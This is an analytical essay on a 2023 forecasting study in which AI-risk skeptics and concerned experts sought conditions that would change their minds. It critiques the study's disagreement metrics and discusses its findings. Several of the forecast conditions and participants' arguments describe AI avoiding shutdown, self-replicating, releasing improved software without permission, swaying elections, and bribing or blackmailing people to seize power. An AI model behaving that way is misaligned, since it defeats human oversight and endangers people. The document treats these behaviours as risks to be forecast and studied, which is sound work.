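This simplifies to (a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b), where the *odds* of p are p/(1 − p). A pair therefore scores high only if a and b are far apart in both probability and log odds.

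VOD is the present disagreement minus the average disagreement after C is settled:

VOD = D now − [pooled P(C) × D if C occurs + pooled P(not-C) × D if it doesn't]

C is "convergent" for the pair if its VOD is positive and "divergent" if its VOD is negative. Dividing the VOD by the pair's present disagreement gives the percent of maximum, where 100% means complete agreement afterwards. Alice and Bob, at 1% and 40%, score 99.3% on transformative growth. The percentage is undefined for a pair who already agree, even if C would make them disagree.

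Two people usually disagree about P(C), so the formula needs a compromise. The institute multiplies their odds for C, takes the square root, and converts the result back into a probability. This is the *geometric mean of odds*:

pooled odds = √(first person's odds × second person's odds)

Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% cause problems for both measures. The VOI formula treats 0 × log 0 as zero by convention, but the code in the post stops with an error when it takes the logarithm of zero. In VOD, a single 0% forecast makes the disagreement infinite.

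### Blake and Yael

The METR finding was the strongest convergent condition in the 2023 study. The study had 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants, which gives 121 pairs with one person from each group. Blake and Yael were the median pair by percent of maximum. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%.

| | Blake's P(U) | Yael's P(U) | Gap in points | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
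| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If the finding occurs | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

Blake's odds for the finding are 0.15/0.85, or 0.176, and Yael's are 0.315/0.685, or 0.460. The square root of their product is 0.285, which gives a pooled probability of 22.17%. The expected disagreement is then 0.2217 × 0.696 + 0.7783 × 0.401, or 0.466. So VOD is 0.026, and dividing it by 0.493 gives 5.35%, which matches the figure in the study.

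Rosenberg and colleagues say that the gap between Blake and Yael will shrink from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points in expectation. That doesn't follow, because 21.48 is 22.7 reduced by 5.35%, and the 5.35% is a fall in divergence, not in the gap. Weighting the two gaps themselves by the pooled probability gives 21.7 points, so the expected narrowing is about 1.0 points, or 4.6%, rather than 1.2 points.

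This correction is small, and the choice of P(C) matters more. The next table recalculates the result with each person's own forecast of the finding. The study doesn't report the rows for Blake's and Yael's own probabilities, but those rows can be calculated from the published forecasts.

| P(C) used | Expected gap in points | Change in expected D |
|---|---|---|
| Blake's, 15% | 20.9 | 9.6% smaller |
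| Pooled, 22.17% | 21.7 | 5.35% smaller |
| Yael's, 31.5% | 22.7 | 0.2% larger |

Yael should expect no narrowing, because coherence requires Yael's expected P(U) after the finding is settled to remain 22.9%, and Blake's forecast hardly changes either way. But Blake thinks the finding is less likely than Yael does, and so expects Yael to be reassured more often than Yael expects to be. All of the narrowing comes from averaging their two probabilities for the finding, P(C). If they had agreed on P(C), the expected gap would have stayed at 22.7 points, as it stayed at 39 for Carol and Dan.

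The decomposition of the gap gives nearly the same answer by another route. Blake and Yael differ by 16.5 points on P(C). Their average P(U|C) exceeds their average P(U|not-C) by about 5.6 points, so different forecasts of the finding account for 16.5% of 5.6, or 0.9 points. The other 21.8 come from different conditional forecasts. (The study doesn't carry out this decomposition either.)

The two methods agree because they measure almost the same thing. Suppose the researcher pooled P(C) by taking the plain average, 23.25%. Relative to their own expectations, Yael would drift down and Blake would drift up, each by half the difference in P(C) times the distance between that person's two conditional forecasts. The two drifts add up to 0.9 points, the part of the gap that the decomposition assigns to P(C). This works for any pair in which the more worried person stays more worried whether or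 not C occurs. The institute's figure is slightly higher only because the geometric mean of odds is closer to Blake's forecast than the plain average is.

On average, the finding should narrow the gap between Blake and Yael by only 1.8 points using Blake's P(C), and not at all using Yael's. But the actual gap will either widen to 30.3 points or narrow to 19.2.

### What pooling does to other pairs

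Under pooling, the expected disagreement can also widen. Riley, a concerned participant at 30%, gave a 20% chance that at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimates of the risk. Riley would go down to 15% if that happened and up to 33.8% if it didn't. Claire, a skeptic at 0.0000001%, gave it a 1% chance and wouldn't change their forecast either way. The pooled probability is 4.8%, much lower than Riley's own, so the formula puts most of the weight on the case where Riley becomes more worried.

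The study reports that Riley and Claire's disagreement will grow by 10.33%, from 30 points to 33.1. As with Blake and Yael, the percentage applies to divergence, and weighting the gaps directly gives 32.9 points. Weighting them with Riley's own 20% leaves the expected gap at 30 points. Only Claire expects the two to move apart, although the label "divergent" might suggest that both do.

An example in the study's appendix shows how far a pooled score can be from what either person believes. One person is 99% sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive and puts doom at 60% whether it does or not. The other gives AGI a 1% chance and puts doom at 60% if it arrives and 0.4% if it doesn't. Their disagreement is now 1.28, and it would fall to zero if AGI arrived and rise to about 1.5 if it didn't. The pooled chance of AGI is 50%, so VOD is about 0.52, or 40% of the maximum. However,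 expected disagreement shrinks by 99% under the first person's forecast of AGI and grows by 18% under the second's.

A compromise may still be reasonable for an outsider who trusts both people equally and wants to rank conditions. Rosenberg and colleagues give two reasons for using the geometric mean of odds: probabilities are "more multiplicative than additive", and the pooled probabilities of C and not-C add up to one. The plain average also has the second property, so only the first reason favors the geometric mean. The choice matters most when one person's forecast is close to zero. For forecasts of 0.1% and 50%, the geometric mean of odds gives 3% and the plain average gives 25%. In a study where skeptics consider most of the alarming conditions very unlikely, the institute's method leans toward the skeptics' view of what will happen. A researcher can show this effect by publishing VOD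 three times, once with each person's P(C) and once with the pooled one.

### Points, odds and information

A change of mind can look large or trivial depending on the scale. The table gives five upward moves on three scales, with the KL divergence as the measure of information:

| Move | Percentage points | Odds multiply by | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.00017 |
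| 0.1% to 1% | 0.9 | 10.1 | 0.0061 |
| 15% to 18% | 3 | 1.24 | 0.0015 |
| 25% to 40% | 15 | 2.0 | 0.024 |
| 50% to 50.9% | 0.9 | 1.04 | 0.00007 |

*Percentage points* are the right scale for anyone weighing harms. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, a move from 0.1% to 1% adds 72 million expected deaths, and so does a move from 50% to 50.9%. Changes in points can also be added together, which is why the decomposition uses them. But points make skeptics look as if they barely change their minds. Someone at 0.1% who multiplies their estimate by ten has moved less than a point, and the gap to someone at 25% is still 24 points.

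The *ratio of odds* measures the strength of evidence. By Bayes' rule, news multiplies a person's odds for U by the probability of that news if U is true, divided by its probability if U is false. Two people who agree on those probabilities will multiply their odds by the same factor, even if their starting odds differ. If the METR finding occurs, Yael's odds go up by a factor of 1.48 and Blake's by 1.10. This is because Yael thinks the finding has a 42% chance in worlds that end in catastrophe and a 28% chance in other worlds, while Blake's figures are 16.5% and 15%. They therefore disagree about how strong the evidence would be, as well as about the starting odds.

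That disagreement has almost no effect on their gap in points. If Blake read the finding as Yael does, Blake's forecast would rise from 0.20% to about 0.30% instead of 0.22%, and the gap after the finding would still be more than 30 points. A researcher who looked only at points might conclude that Blake was ignoring the evidence, even though fully accepting Yael's reading would have moved Blake's forecast by only about a tenth of a point. Ratios are better for comparing how people interpret news, but they can make an unimportant change look large. A change from one in a billion to one in a million multiplies the odds by 1,000 and would rarely affect any decision.

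VOI, the *expected information*, also depends on how likely the condition is, which the other two scales reflect only if the researcher averages over both outcomes. Suppose a skeptic whose forecast is 0.1% would raise it to 1% if the METR finding occurred, but gives the finding only a 1% chance. The VOI is 0.00006, or 1.8% of the skeptic's maximum, even though the forecast would rise tenfold. Because it accounts for likelihood, expected information is the best of the three scales for deciding which conditions are worth an hour of each forecaster's time. It is less suited to finding early warnings, because an alarming event scores low if forecasters think it is unlikely.

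Rosenberg and colleagues used logarithms to give more weight to small moves near zero, but their formula still assigns almost nine times as much information to a move from 15% to 18% as to one from 0.1% to 0.2%. Logarithms do reduce the imbalance, since squared differences in probability would make the ratio 900 to one. The ranking reverses only when VOI is divided by each person's maximum, which gives a POM of 4.9% for the move from 0.1% to 0.2% and 0.8% for the move from 15% to 18%. POM is therefore a better measure than raw VOI for a reader who shares the researchers' intuition.

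VOD is less sensitive to small probabilities than a pure ratio is, but they still affect it. Claire's 0.0000001% matches a skeptic's starting forecast, which the skeptic later said should have been one in a million. If Claire's figure were one in a million, the disagreement with Riley would be 1.69 instead of 2.59, although the gap is 30 points in both cases. The percentage of the maximum would hardly change, from −10.3% to −10.8%. For groups with members at such extremes, percentages of the maximum are safer than raw scores for VOD too.

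### Information and decisions

In decision analysis, "value of information" has a different meaning, which involves the losses from acting on a wrong belief. *Value of Imperfect Information* (Doss-Gollin, 2026) gives the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 30%. Carrying it costs $5, and getting caught in the rain without it costs $50. Without further information, the best choice is to carry the umbrella, which costs $5. Someone who knew the weather in advance would carry it only on rainy days, at an average cost of $1.50, so perfect information is worth $3.50.

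Suppose a weather report would move the chance of rain to 20% or 40%, with equal probability. By the institute's formula, this report scores 4% of the maximum, more than the top 2030 condition scored for the median member of either group in 2023. But the umbrella is worth carrying whenever the chance of rain is above 10%, so the person will carry it either way, and the report has no value to them.

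*A simplified method for value of information using constructed scales* (2023), a paper on managing migratory birds, splits the value of perfect information into two parts: how relevant an uncertainty is to the decision, and how large the uncertainty is. The institute's VOI leaves out relevance. Researchers studying a disagreement don't need it, because they want to know what would change people's minds. But a government choosing which evaluations to fund has to account for relevance itself, by working out at what probability of catastrophe it would act differently. If it would act the same way at 1% as at 25%, a condition that moved everyone's estimates within that range could have a high VOI without changing what the government should do.

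## What the 2023 study of skeptics and concerned experts found

Blake, Yael, Riley and Claire took part in a study that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 to find out why the 2022 tournament had ended without agreement. The study was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible explanations for the disagreement: the two sides had not engaged with each other enough, they expected different things to happen by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or they differed in outlook on matters well beyond AI.

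### Recruitment and eight weeks of work

The 11 skeptics came from the 2022 tournament, where each had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. The researchers or other participants had also noticed their well-argued forecasts and cooperative manner. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

For the concerned group, the institute wanted people likely to give a figure above 10%. It started with names from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalist researchers who knew AI well. Several of the 11 it chose had strong public forecasting records. The thresholds were loose in practice, since the highest starting forecast among the skeptics was 3% and the lowest among the concerned participants was 4%.

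The institute asked participants to work three to ten hours a week. The median skeptic worked 80 hours in total and the median concerned participant 31. Some of the difference came from the skeptics' extra preparation. They had to read essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, and most attended three question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The study therefore tested whether skeptics change their minds after a thorough introduction to the case for AI risk more than it tested whether concerned people change theirs after a thorough introduction to the case against it.

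Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarized each other's views and looked for conditions that might change their forecasts. Staff moderated about 35 of these calls. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 of them into ten-minute questions and allotted about an hour each to four questions.

### How far the forecasts moved

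By the end, the skeptics' median forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. The skeptics' mean, however, fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. With only 11 skeptics, a drop of one percentage point in a single forecast is enough to lower the mean that much, so it is hard to say that the skeptics moved toward the concerned group at all.

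Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited the response of governments and the public to AI risk, which was changing quickly in the weeks after GPT-4 came out. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because so many leading figures had signed a public statement about the danger. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking about regulation, which they had mostly left out of their original model. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had shifted some probability from existential catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and one gave no reason. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

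News probably accounts for a good part of the concerned group's five-point fall. The study had no comparison group that followed the same news without taking part in the debate, so nobody can separate the two effects.

Participants in such exercises often change their views little. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2022 tournament had ended the same way, even though it rewarded persuasive arguments. For comparison, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents on a shared study. About 34% of respondents said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said that neither had, and 41% said it was complicated.

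The definition of existential catastrophe explains only a little of the gap between the two groups. The study defined it as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion for a million years. Many skeptics stressed how hard it would be to kill everybody, so Rosenberg and colleagues also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of people within five years. The median skeptic's answer was 1%, ten times the skeptics' median for existential catastrophe, but the median concerned participant's was 32%.

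### Whether the two sides understood each other

After the 2022 tournament, some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for AI risk. To check this, researchers in the 2023 study asked all participants at the end for the three best arguments on each side. The skeptics and the concerned participants gave largely the same answers. Both groups said that skeptics think extinction would require many separate things to go wrong, and that they distrust theoretical arguments without real examples. Both also said that concerned people think alignment is technically hard, progress is fast, and competition will make developers careless.

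The groups' summaries of each other's arguments had some omissions. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' account left out the concerned group's leading argument, that humanity's *survival* requires many things to go right. The skeptics' argument that 2100 is too soon for AI to become that dangerous is also not among the main points that the researchers drew from the concerned group's summaries, although at least one concerned participant mentioned delays in putting AI to use. The long-range forecasts showed that timing was one of the biggest differences between the groups.

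Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. Six of the concerned participants were satisfied and three were not. Rosenberg and colleagues call all this "moderate evidence" against the idea that the groups disagreed because of a lack of engagement, which seems about right. They accept that a deeper kind of understanding may take longer than eight weeks.

### Forecasts of 2030 and what they would mean

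If the disagreement came from different short-term expectations, the groups should have disagreed about how likely the conditions were but agreed about what would follow from them. The table gives each group's median forecasts for eight conditions, with the concerned group's first. All but the last condition resolve by about 2030.

| Condition | P(C) | U if C occurs | U if C does not occur |
|---|---|---|---|
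| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 32.4% / 0.10% |
| Median superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 16.7% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are at declared war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% | 18.9% / 0.12% |
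| Superforecasters think technology able to cause extinction is over 90% likely by 2100 | 40% / 20% | 25% / 0.75% | 25% / 0.19% |
| AI sways a democratic election on its own initiative | 2% / 0.3% | 20% / 1% | 20.9% / 0.10% |
| US economy grows by 4% a year on average from 2023 to 2030 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.10% | 25% / 0.10% |
| World economy grows by more than 15% in some year before 2070 | 43% / 2% | 26% / 0.50% | 19.8% / 0.10% |

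Although the groups expected different things, the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe is at least 20 times the skeptics' under every condition in the table. The skeptics also did not always expect slower progress. They thought AI was more likely to solve novel mathematical problems than the concerned group did (20% against 10%), and slightly more likely to reach the study's coding milestone (70% against 65%).

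Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that any one of these conditions could explain roughly 5–10% of the disagreement. That range is approximate because it depends on averaging the two sides' forecasts of the condition.

The conditions in the study were more informative for individuals than the group results suggest, because the most informative condition differed from person to person. For each participant's own best 2030 condition, the median score was 5.29% of the maximum information in the concerned group and 9.53% among the skeptics. In each group, this was more than twice the median for the condition that ranked best overall.

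Six conditions had no informational value for the median member of either group. One was US economic growth of 4% a year, which more than half of the participants on each side saw as irrelevant to AI risk. Some pointed out that the economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s, so such growth needn't have anything to do with AI. Another was that AI alone would write five review articles in respectable journals and five apps that reached Apple's top ten. The rest were mandatory government testing of AI systems, a wide partisan split over AI among American voters, and two questions about whether intelligent systems tend to seek resources and self-preservation. One of those two was about a hypothetical panel of biologists, neuroscientists, anthropologists and complexity researchers voting on the theory, and the other was the question about peer-reviewed examples.

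### The condition most likely to narrow the gap

The METR finding narrowed the disagreement between the groups more than any other 2030 condition. One of the two versions of this question ranked first for 49 of the 121 pairs. The next best condition, an AI that writes and releases better software for creating AI without being asked, ranked first for only seven.

The groups would still be far apart, though, because even the METR finding would raise the median skeptic's forecast only to 1%. Most of the expected narrowing comes from the case where METR doesn't find these abilities by 2030. The concerned group would then lower its forecasts a little, having seen years of progress without the abilities appearing. For the median pair, Blake and Yael, the expected narrowing was about one percentage point of a 23-point gap.

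Flint, a skeptic, and Riley, in the concerned group, disagreed strongly about how likely the finding was, but this explained little of the gap between their forecasts of catastrophe. Flint gave the finding a 1% chance, and Riley gave it 55%. Flint's forecast of catastrophe would be 1.3% with the finding and 1.1% without it. Riley's would be 35% with it and 23.9% without it. By the institute's measure, settling the question removes 23% of their disagreement on average. But Kitagawa's decomposition, applied to the same figures, attributes only about 3 of the 29 percentage points between their catastrophe forecasts to their different forecasts of the finding.

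Participants also interpreted the finding differently. Rosenberg and colleagues say at one point that it would make nearly everyone more worried, but the comments they quote from the concerned group are more mixed. Xander would add ten points because dangerous AI would be closer than expected. Zoe would be slightly reassured that someone was testing AI well enough to catch this behavior. Among the skeptics, only James thought the abilities probably weren't dangerous. James pointed out that an AI might barely pass, that having the abilities doesn't mean using them to harm anyone, and that a positive result would lead people to work harder on safeguards. As a result, the finding would not change the gap for many pairs and would widen it for a few.

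The other fairly strong converging condition was a hundredfold fall, within one month, in the computing power needed for the best performance on a leading benchmark. Both groups thought this was very unlikely unless AI was improving itself. The median concerned participant gave such a fall a 15% chance, and the median skeptic gave it 2%.

### Red flags and green flags

Unlikely events score low on information, so Rosenberg and colleagues also list "red flags" and "green flags", events that would greatly raise or lower a group's forecast even if they are unlikely to happen.

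The skeptics' red flags were all cases of AI doing or being able to do serious harm. Their median forecast would rise to 1.3% after a series of escalating AI disasters, and to 1% after the METR finding or an AI's interference in an election. Skeptics tended to argue that AI wouldn't be that dangerous by 2030 and that society would respond well to early signs of trouble, and such a series of disasters would contradict both claims. Their green flags were events that would slow AI down. If corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level, the median skeptic would halve their forecast to 0.05%. An enforced international pause of six months would lower it only to 0.09%.

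For the concerned group, the clearest red flag was a war between major powers, which would raise their median forecast to 40%. The largest green flag was a solution in principle to the alignment problem, which would lower it to 2%. A language model that worked well but could never be made to describe violence would lower it to 8%, mainly because the question also required a robust theoretical explanation of why the model was safe. Several participants said that producing such an explanation would mean people had come to understand how these models work.

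These lists show that events much like those the concerned group predicts could alarm a skeptic. But even after their worst red flag, the skeptics' estimate of the risk would be far below the concerned group's initial estimate.

### Whose change of mind would count

For both groups, the most informative 2030 condition was people like themselves changing their risk estimates. For skeptics, it was superforecasters raising theirs to 5%, and for concerned participants, it was alignment researchers halving theirs.

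Each group gave much less weight to the other's authorities than to its own. A change of mind by the superforecasters scored 1.15% of the maximum for skeptics and 0.43% for the concerned group. A change of mind by the alignment researchers scored 2.43% for the concerned group and zero for the median skeptic. Of the nine skeptics who answered the question about the researchers, seven forecast no change in their own views and two forecast that they would be less worried. Gus, a skeptic, said of the researchers, "They seem to think very differently to me", and wanted to know why they had changed their minds before following them.

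This made the alignment researchers' change of mind the most divergent condition. As with Riley and Claire, if it didn't happen, the concerned participants would become more worried, while most skeptics would not change their views.

Rosenberg and colleagues think participants are more likely to be treating a trusted person's change of mind as a sign of strong new evidence than simply following their friends and coworkers. That deference would be reasonable, but it makes conditions about other people's forecasts less helpful for explaining the disagreement. A condition such as "superforecasters reach 5%" doesn't identify the evidence that would convince superforecasters. To find out, a researcher would have to ask what could change their minds.

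The skeptics' second most informative condition, on technology that could cause extinction, has the same problem because it relies on a superforecaster panel's judgment.

### Disagreement over what fast growth would mean

The two groups differed very widely on P(C) for the question about growth above 15% in a single year before 2070. The concerned participants' forecasts ran from 15% to 75%, and the skeptics' from 0.1% to 11.2%. This was also the most informative question for the concerned group, at 8.93% of the maximum.

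The growth question was one of the strongest divergent conditions, although a question like it brought the imaginary Alice and Bob together, because the participants couldn't agree on whether growth would be good or bad news. Ten of the 22 would raise their forecasts of catastrophe, eight would lower them and four wouldn't change them. Both groups were split. Six concerned participants would be less worried and five more worried, while among the skeptics two would be less worried, five would be more worried and four wouldn't change their forecasts.

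Some, like Stella, saw growth as a sign of control, while others, like Vincent, saw it as a sign of danger. Hank, a skeptic, added that society might be more vulnerable to failures in technology created by AI if the whole world shared it.

Agreeing on the growth forecast would therefore do little to resolve the wider dispute. A person with the concerned group's median answers for this question would put the probability of catastrophe at 22.4%. If that person changed only their probability of explosive growth, to the skeptics' 2%, their estimate would fall to 19.9%. Economists and AI researchers have argued at length over whether AI will cause explosive growth, and Rosenberg and colleagues reasonably suggest spending more of that effort on what such growth would imply about risk.

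### The next thousand years

At one participant's suggestion, the researchers also surveyed all participants about the longer term. Both groups thought it very likely that "powerful AI", meaning AI that outperforms humans on more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work, would exist by 2100. The skeptics' median estimate was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%.

Both groups were asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never". Some participants added that such a change needn't be bad.

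The researchers asked three of the skeptics why they expected a long delay after powerful AI arrives. These skeptics expected a "long tail" of important tasks that still need people, as had happened with self-driving cars. They thought physical abilities would lag behind mental ones and AI might run out of useful training data. They also thought society might decide not to use the technology widely. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without wide deployment, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

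The survey also asked about a set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10. These are the median forecasts of when at least one of them would happen:

| Period | Concerned | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

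Over the whole thousand years, the concerned group put the total risk at 40% and the skeptics put it at 30%. The concerned group placed nearly all of its risk in this century, while the skeptics placed most of theirs later. 80,000 Hours' main lesson from the study was that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years.

The skeptics' median forecasts add up to about 110%, since medians needn't sum to 100%. Their total for the three periods is therefore 39.6% if the medians are added, but 30% if their median for "not by 3023" is subtracted from 100%. The two groups' totals are close either way, though at least three-quarters of the concerned participants were less optimistic about the thousand years than the median skeptic.

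A more serious problem is that the groups may have had different outcomes in mind. For the period up to 2100, the concerned group's median for AI deliberately causing extinction was 12%, and the skeptics' was 0.02%. For AI causing it unintentionally, the medians were 3% and 0.01%, and for people using AI to cause it, 0.5% and 0.03%. The skeptics gave a higher figure than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, for a large drop in well-being through human misuse of AI. Two people could both say 35% for the whole set of outcomes, with one thinking mostly of extinction and the other mostly of lower well-being. So although the survey shows that the skeptics didn't think AI was harmless, it doesn't show that the groups would agree about extinction given enough time.

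### Why the long-run forecasts differ

The participants' comments suggest that this long-run disagreement comes mainly from different views on how fast AI will become much more powerful than people and whether it will then have goals that lead it to kill them.

On speed, skeptics thought extinction would require new breakthroughs and much better robots, and that society adopts new technology slowly. Concerned participants replied that clever combinations of existing methods might be enough, and that AI would then speed up its own development. Quentin argued that AI wouldn't need robots, since it could bribe or blackmail people to act for it, or do damage through computers.

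Skeptics argued that a mind could have many different goals, few of which require everyone to die. Gus put the chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and thought some other skeptics would find this high. Blake asked who would bother to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Ash and Dean argued that violence and deception take a lot of resources and are risky, so an intelligent system might avoid them.

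Most concerned participants thought that AI, without hating anyone, might remove humans as a threat or use up the resources they live on while pursuing something else. Stella argued that even limited goals can lead a system to seek power. She also thought somebody would eventually build an AI with an unlimited goal, and that a safer system might be too restricted to stop it. But she saw a good argument on the other side. If AI progresses smoothly, a very capable system would be surrounded by others nearly as capable, and many of them might aim to keep the existing order.

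These are disagreements about facts that evidence could in principle settle. But most of that evidence won't be available by 2030, and some of it might become available only once the AI systems in question exist.

### Differences that go beyond AI

Rosenberg and colleagues also noticed that participants kept returning to the same general beliefs. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and rarely follows anyone's theory. Concerned participants more often started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was the claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would soon be extinct. The concerned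 group thought it was the claim that humans could go on living safely beside something smarter than themselves.

The researchers add that the concerned group put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned whether this is a difference in worldview. One pointed out that nobody had checked whether the concerned participants reason this way on other subjects. If they do it only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another suggested that the concerned position itself requires such arguments, because someone who expects the future to break with the past has to explain how, while a skeptic can point out that AI has never wiped anyone out.

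A third participant in that discussion accepted this but thought it didn't help the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong whatever the reason for making them. The participant also thought the arguments' failure to persuade people with excellent forecasting records was a strong sign that they were weak. That objection has some merit, although those records come mostly from questions that resolved within two years.

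This explanation has much less evidence than the others. The researchers inferred it from comments and from the pattern of deference to peers, and didn't measure anyone's outlook separately from their views on AI.

### Limits of the study

The Forecasting Research Institute kept the study small so that it could get many hours of work from carefully chosen people. But 22 people recruited because they disagreed can't represent experts or forecasters in general. Nearly all of the skeptics were superforecasters and none of the concerned group came from that pool, so the groups differed in profession and training as well as in their views about AI. They may also have differed in personality. The institute observed that the skeptics were better at meeting deadlines and answering email, and might be more conscientious. Some early readers guessed that the concerned group might be more open to new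 experience, but no one tested either idea.

The small numbers also make the rankings uncertain. In the researchers' analysis, the concerned group's top conditions stayed near the top after accounting for chance, but many others were too close to rank with confidence.

Group medians can mislead in less obvious ways. The median concerned participant expected to learn nothing from whether a partisan split over AI occurred, even though the group's median forecast of catastrophe was 30% if it did and 16.9% if it didn't. Those two figures come from different people, and most of the group gave the same forecast in both cases, though that forecast varied from person to person. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge the problem and compared all 121 pairs for the METR finding, but they call that comparison preliminary.

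The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* contains data and code for further analysis. The file lists each person's P(U), P(C) and P(U|C) for every condition they answered. Eve, for example, gave a 3% chance of catastrophe both overall and if AI-assisted cyberattacks became common and one breach killed or injured at least 100 people. Because participants revised P(U) during the study, the same person can have different values of P(U) for different conditions. A pair's gap can therefore vary between conditions even before anyone learns whether those conditions are met.

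Participants considered only one condition at a time, so the events of the next few years could together explain more than 5–10% of the disagreement. If METR finds dangerous abilities, for example, AI is presumably also more likely to write and release its own software. Several such events might move a skeptic much further than any one of them, or the later ones might add almost nothing to the first. The Forecasting Research Institute lists their combined effect among its open questions.

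Most of the conditions resolve by 2030, while the catastrophe question runs to 2100. The researchers accept that seven years may be too few to tell people much about the following 70. They also accept that better questions might exist, and they invited readers to propose some. They suggest that when people disagree a lot, no single question is likely to help much, because if one existed they would already disagree less. The example of Alice and Bob shows that this isn't always true. The researchers looked for conditions like Alice and Bob's and didn't find any, which is more informative than the general argument.

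Nobody knows how good people are at conditional forecasts, and the participants often called their own numbers speculative. The concerned group reversed its position on escalating disasters after an hour's thought instead of ten minutes, which is a reason for caution. The 2030 deadlines will at least allow a check on P(C). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* says the institute will use questions resolving then to see whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term risks. Even a clear answer would not settle how far to trust the more accurate group about 2100.

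## What a result shows about evidence, worldview and values

Someone who doesn't react to one piece of news may be closed to all news, or may simply think that this piece has nothing to do with the risk, and their three numbers would look the same in both cases. This makes it hard to draw larger conclusions from a set of conditional forecasts, for instance that one side ignores evidence or that the two sides have different values. Rosenberg and colleagues move toward such a conclusion when they argue that if the groups disagreed only about facts concerning AI, learning a new fact should change people's minds, so the lack of movement suggests a disagreement that goes beyond AI. But that depends on whether people think the new fact bears on the risk.

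### Four patterns

Before interpreting a pair's answers, the researcher has to decide when two forecasts count as equal. A useful standard is the person's own consistency. If someone answers the same question twice, a week apart, and the answers differ by a tenth, a difference of a tenth between P(U|C) and P(U|not-C) means little. Rounding matters too. If a person's forecast is 0.1% and they answer to one decimal place, the smallest changes they can report are doubling the forecast and dropping it to zero.

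After that, the researcher can sort each pair's answers into one of four patterns:

| Pattern | What it supports | What else could produce it | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared: both people give similar forecasts if C occurs, and similar forecasts if it doesn't | They disagree about how likely C is | C nearly restates U, or one person copied the other | Why do you differ on C, and what would settle that sooner? |
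| Responsive but different: C moves both the same way, from different levels | They see C as the same kind of news and disagree about something else | They picture milder and worse versions of C | How likely is C in worlds that end in catastrophe, and in worlds that don't? |
| Opposite: C worries one person and reassures the other | They have different accounts of how C is connected to U | A detail in the rules for C, or a causal answer from one of them | What if C happens in this particular way? |
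| Flat: C changes nothing for at least one person | That person doesn't treat C as evidence about U | Any of the five explanations below, or a careless default answer | What about something more serious? |

Matching forecasts are the easiest result to interpret, but people can also arrive at them by copying each other. In 2023, one skeptic doubled a forecast because most other participants had given higher ones, citing the "wisdom of the crowds". Collecting conditional forecasts before people see each other's answers avoids this.

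Pascal, a concerned participant, and Ash, a skeptic, are an example of the responsive pattern. They considered an AI that, without being asked, writes software better than itself at writing AI software and releases it without permission. Pascal gave this a 75% chance of happening by 2030, and Ash 10%. If it happened, Pascal's probability of catastrophe would rise from 9% to 10%, and Ash's from 0.1% to 0.12%. By Bayes' rule, Pascal's figures imply that the event is 83% likely in worlds that end in catastrophe and 74% likely in the others, while Ash's imply 12% and 10%. They therefore agree fairly well about how strong the evidence would be. Kitagawa's decomposition attributes only 1.3 of the 8.9 percentage points between them to their different forecasts of the event. Most of their disagreement must come from whatever led them to 9% and 0.1%, so the researcher should ask about that next.

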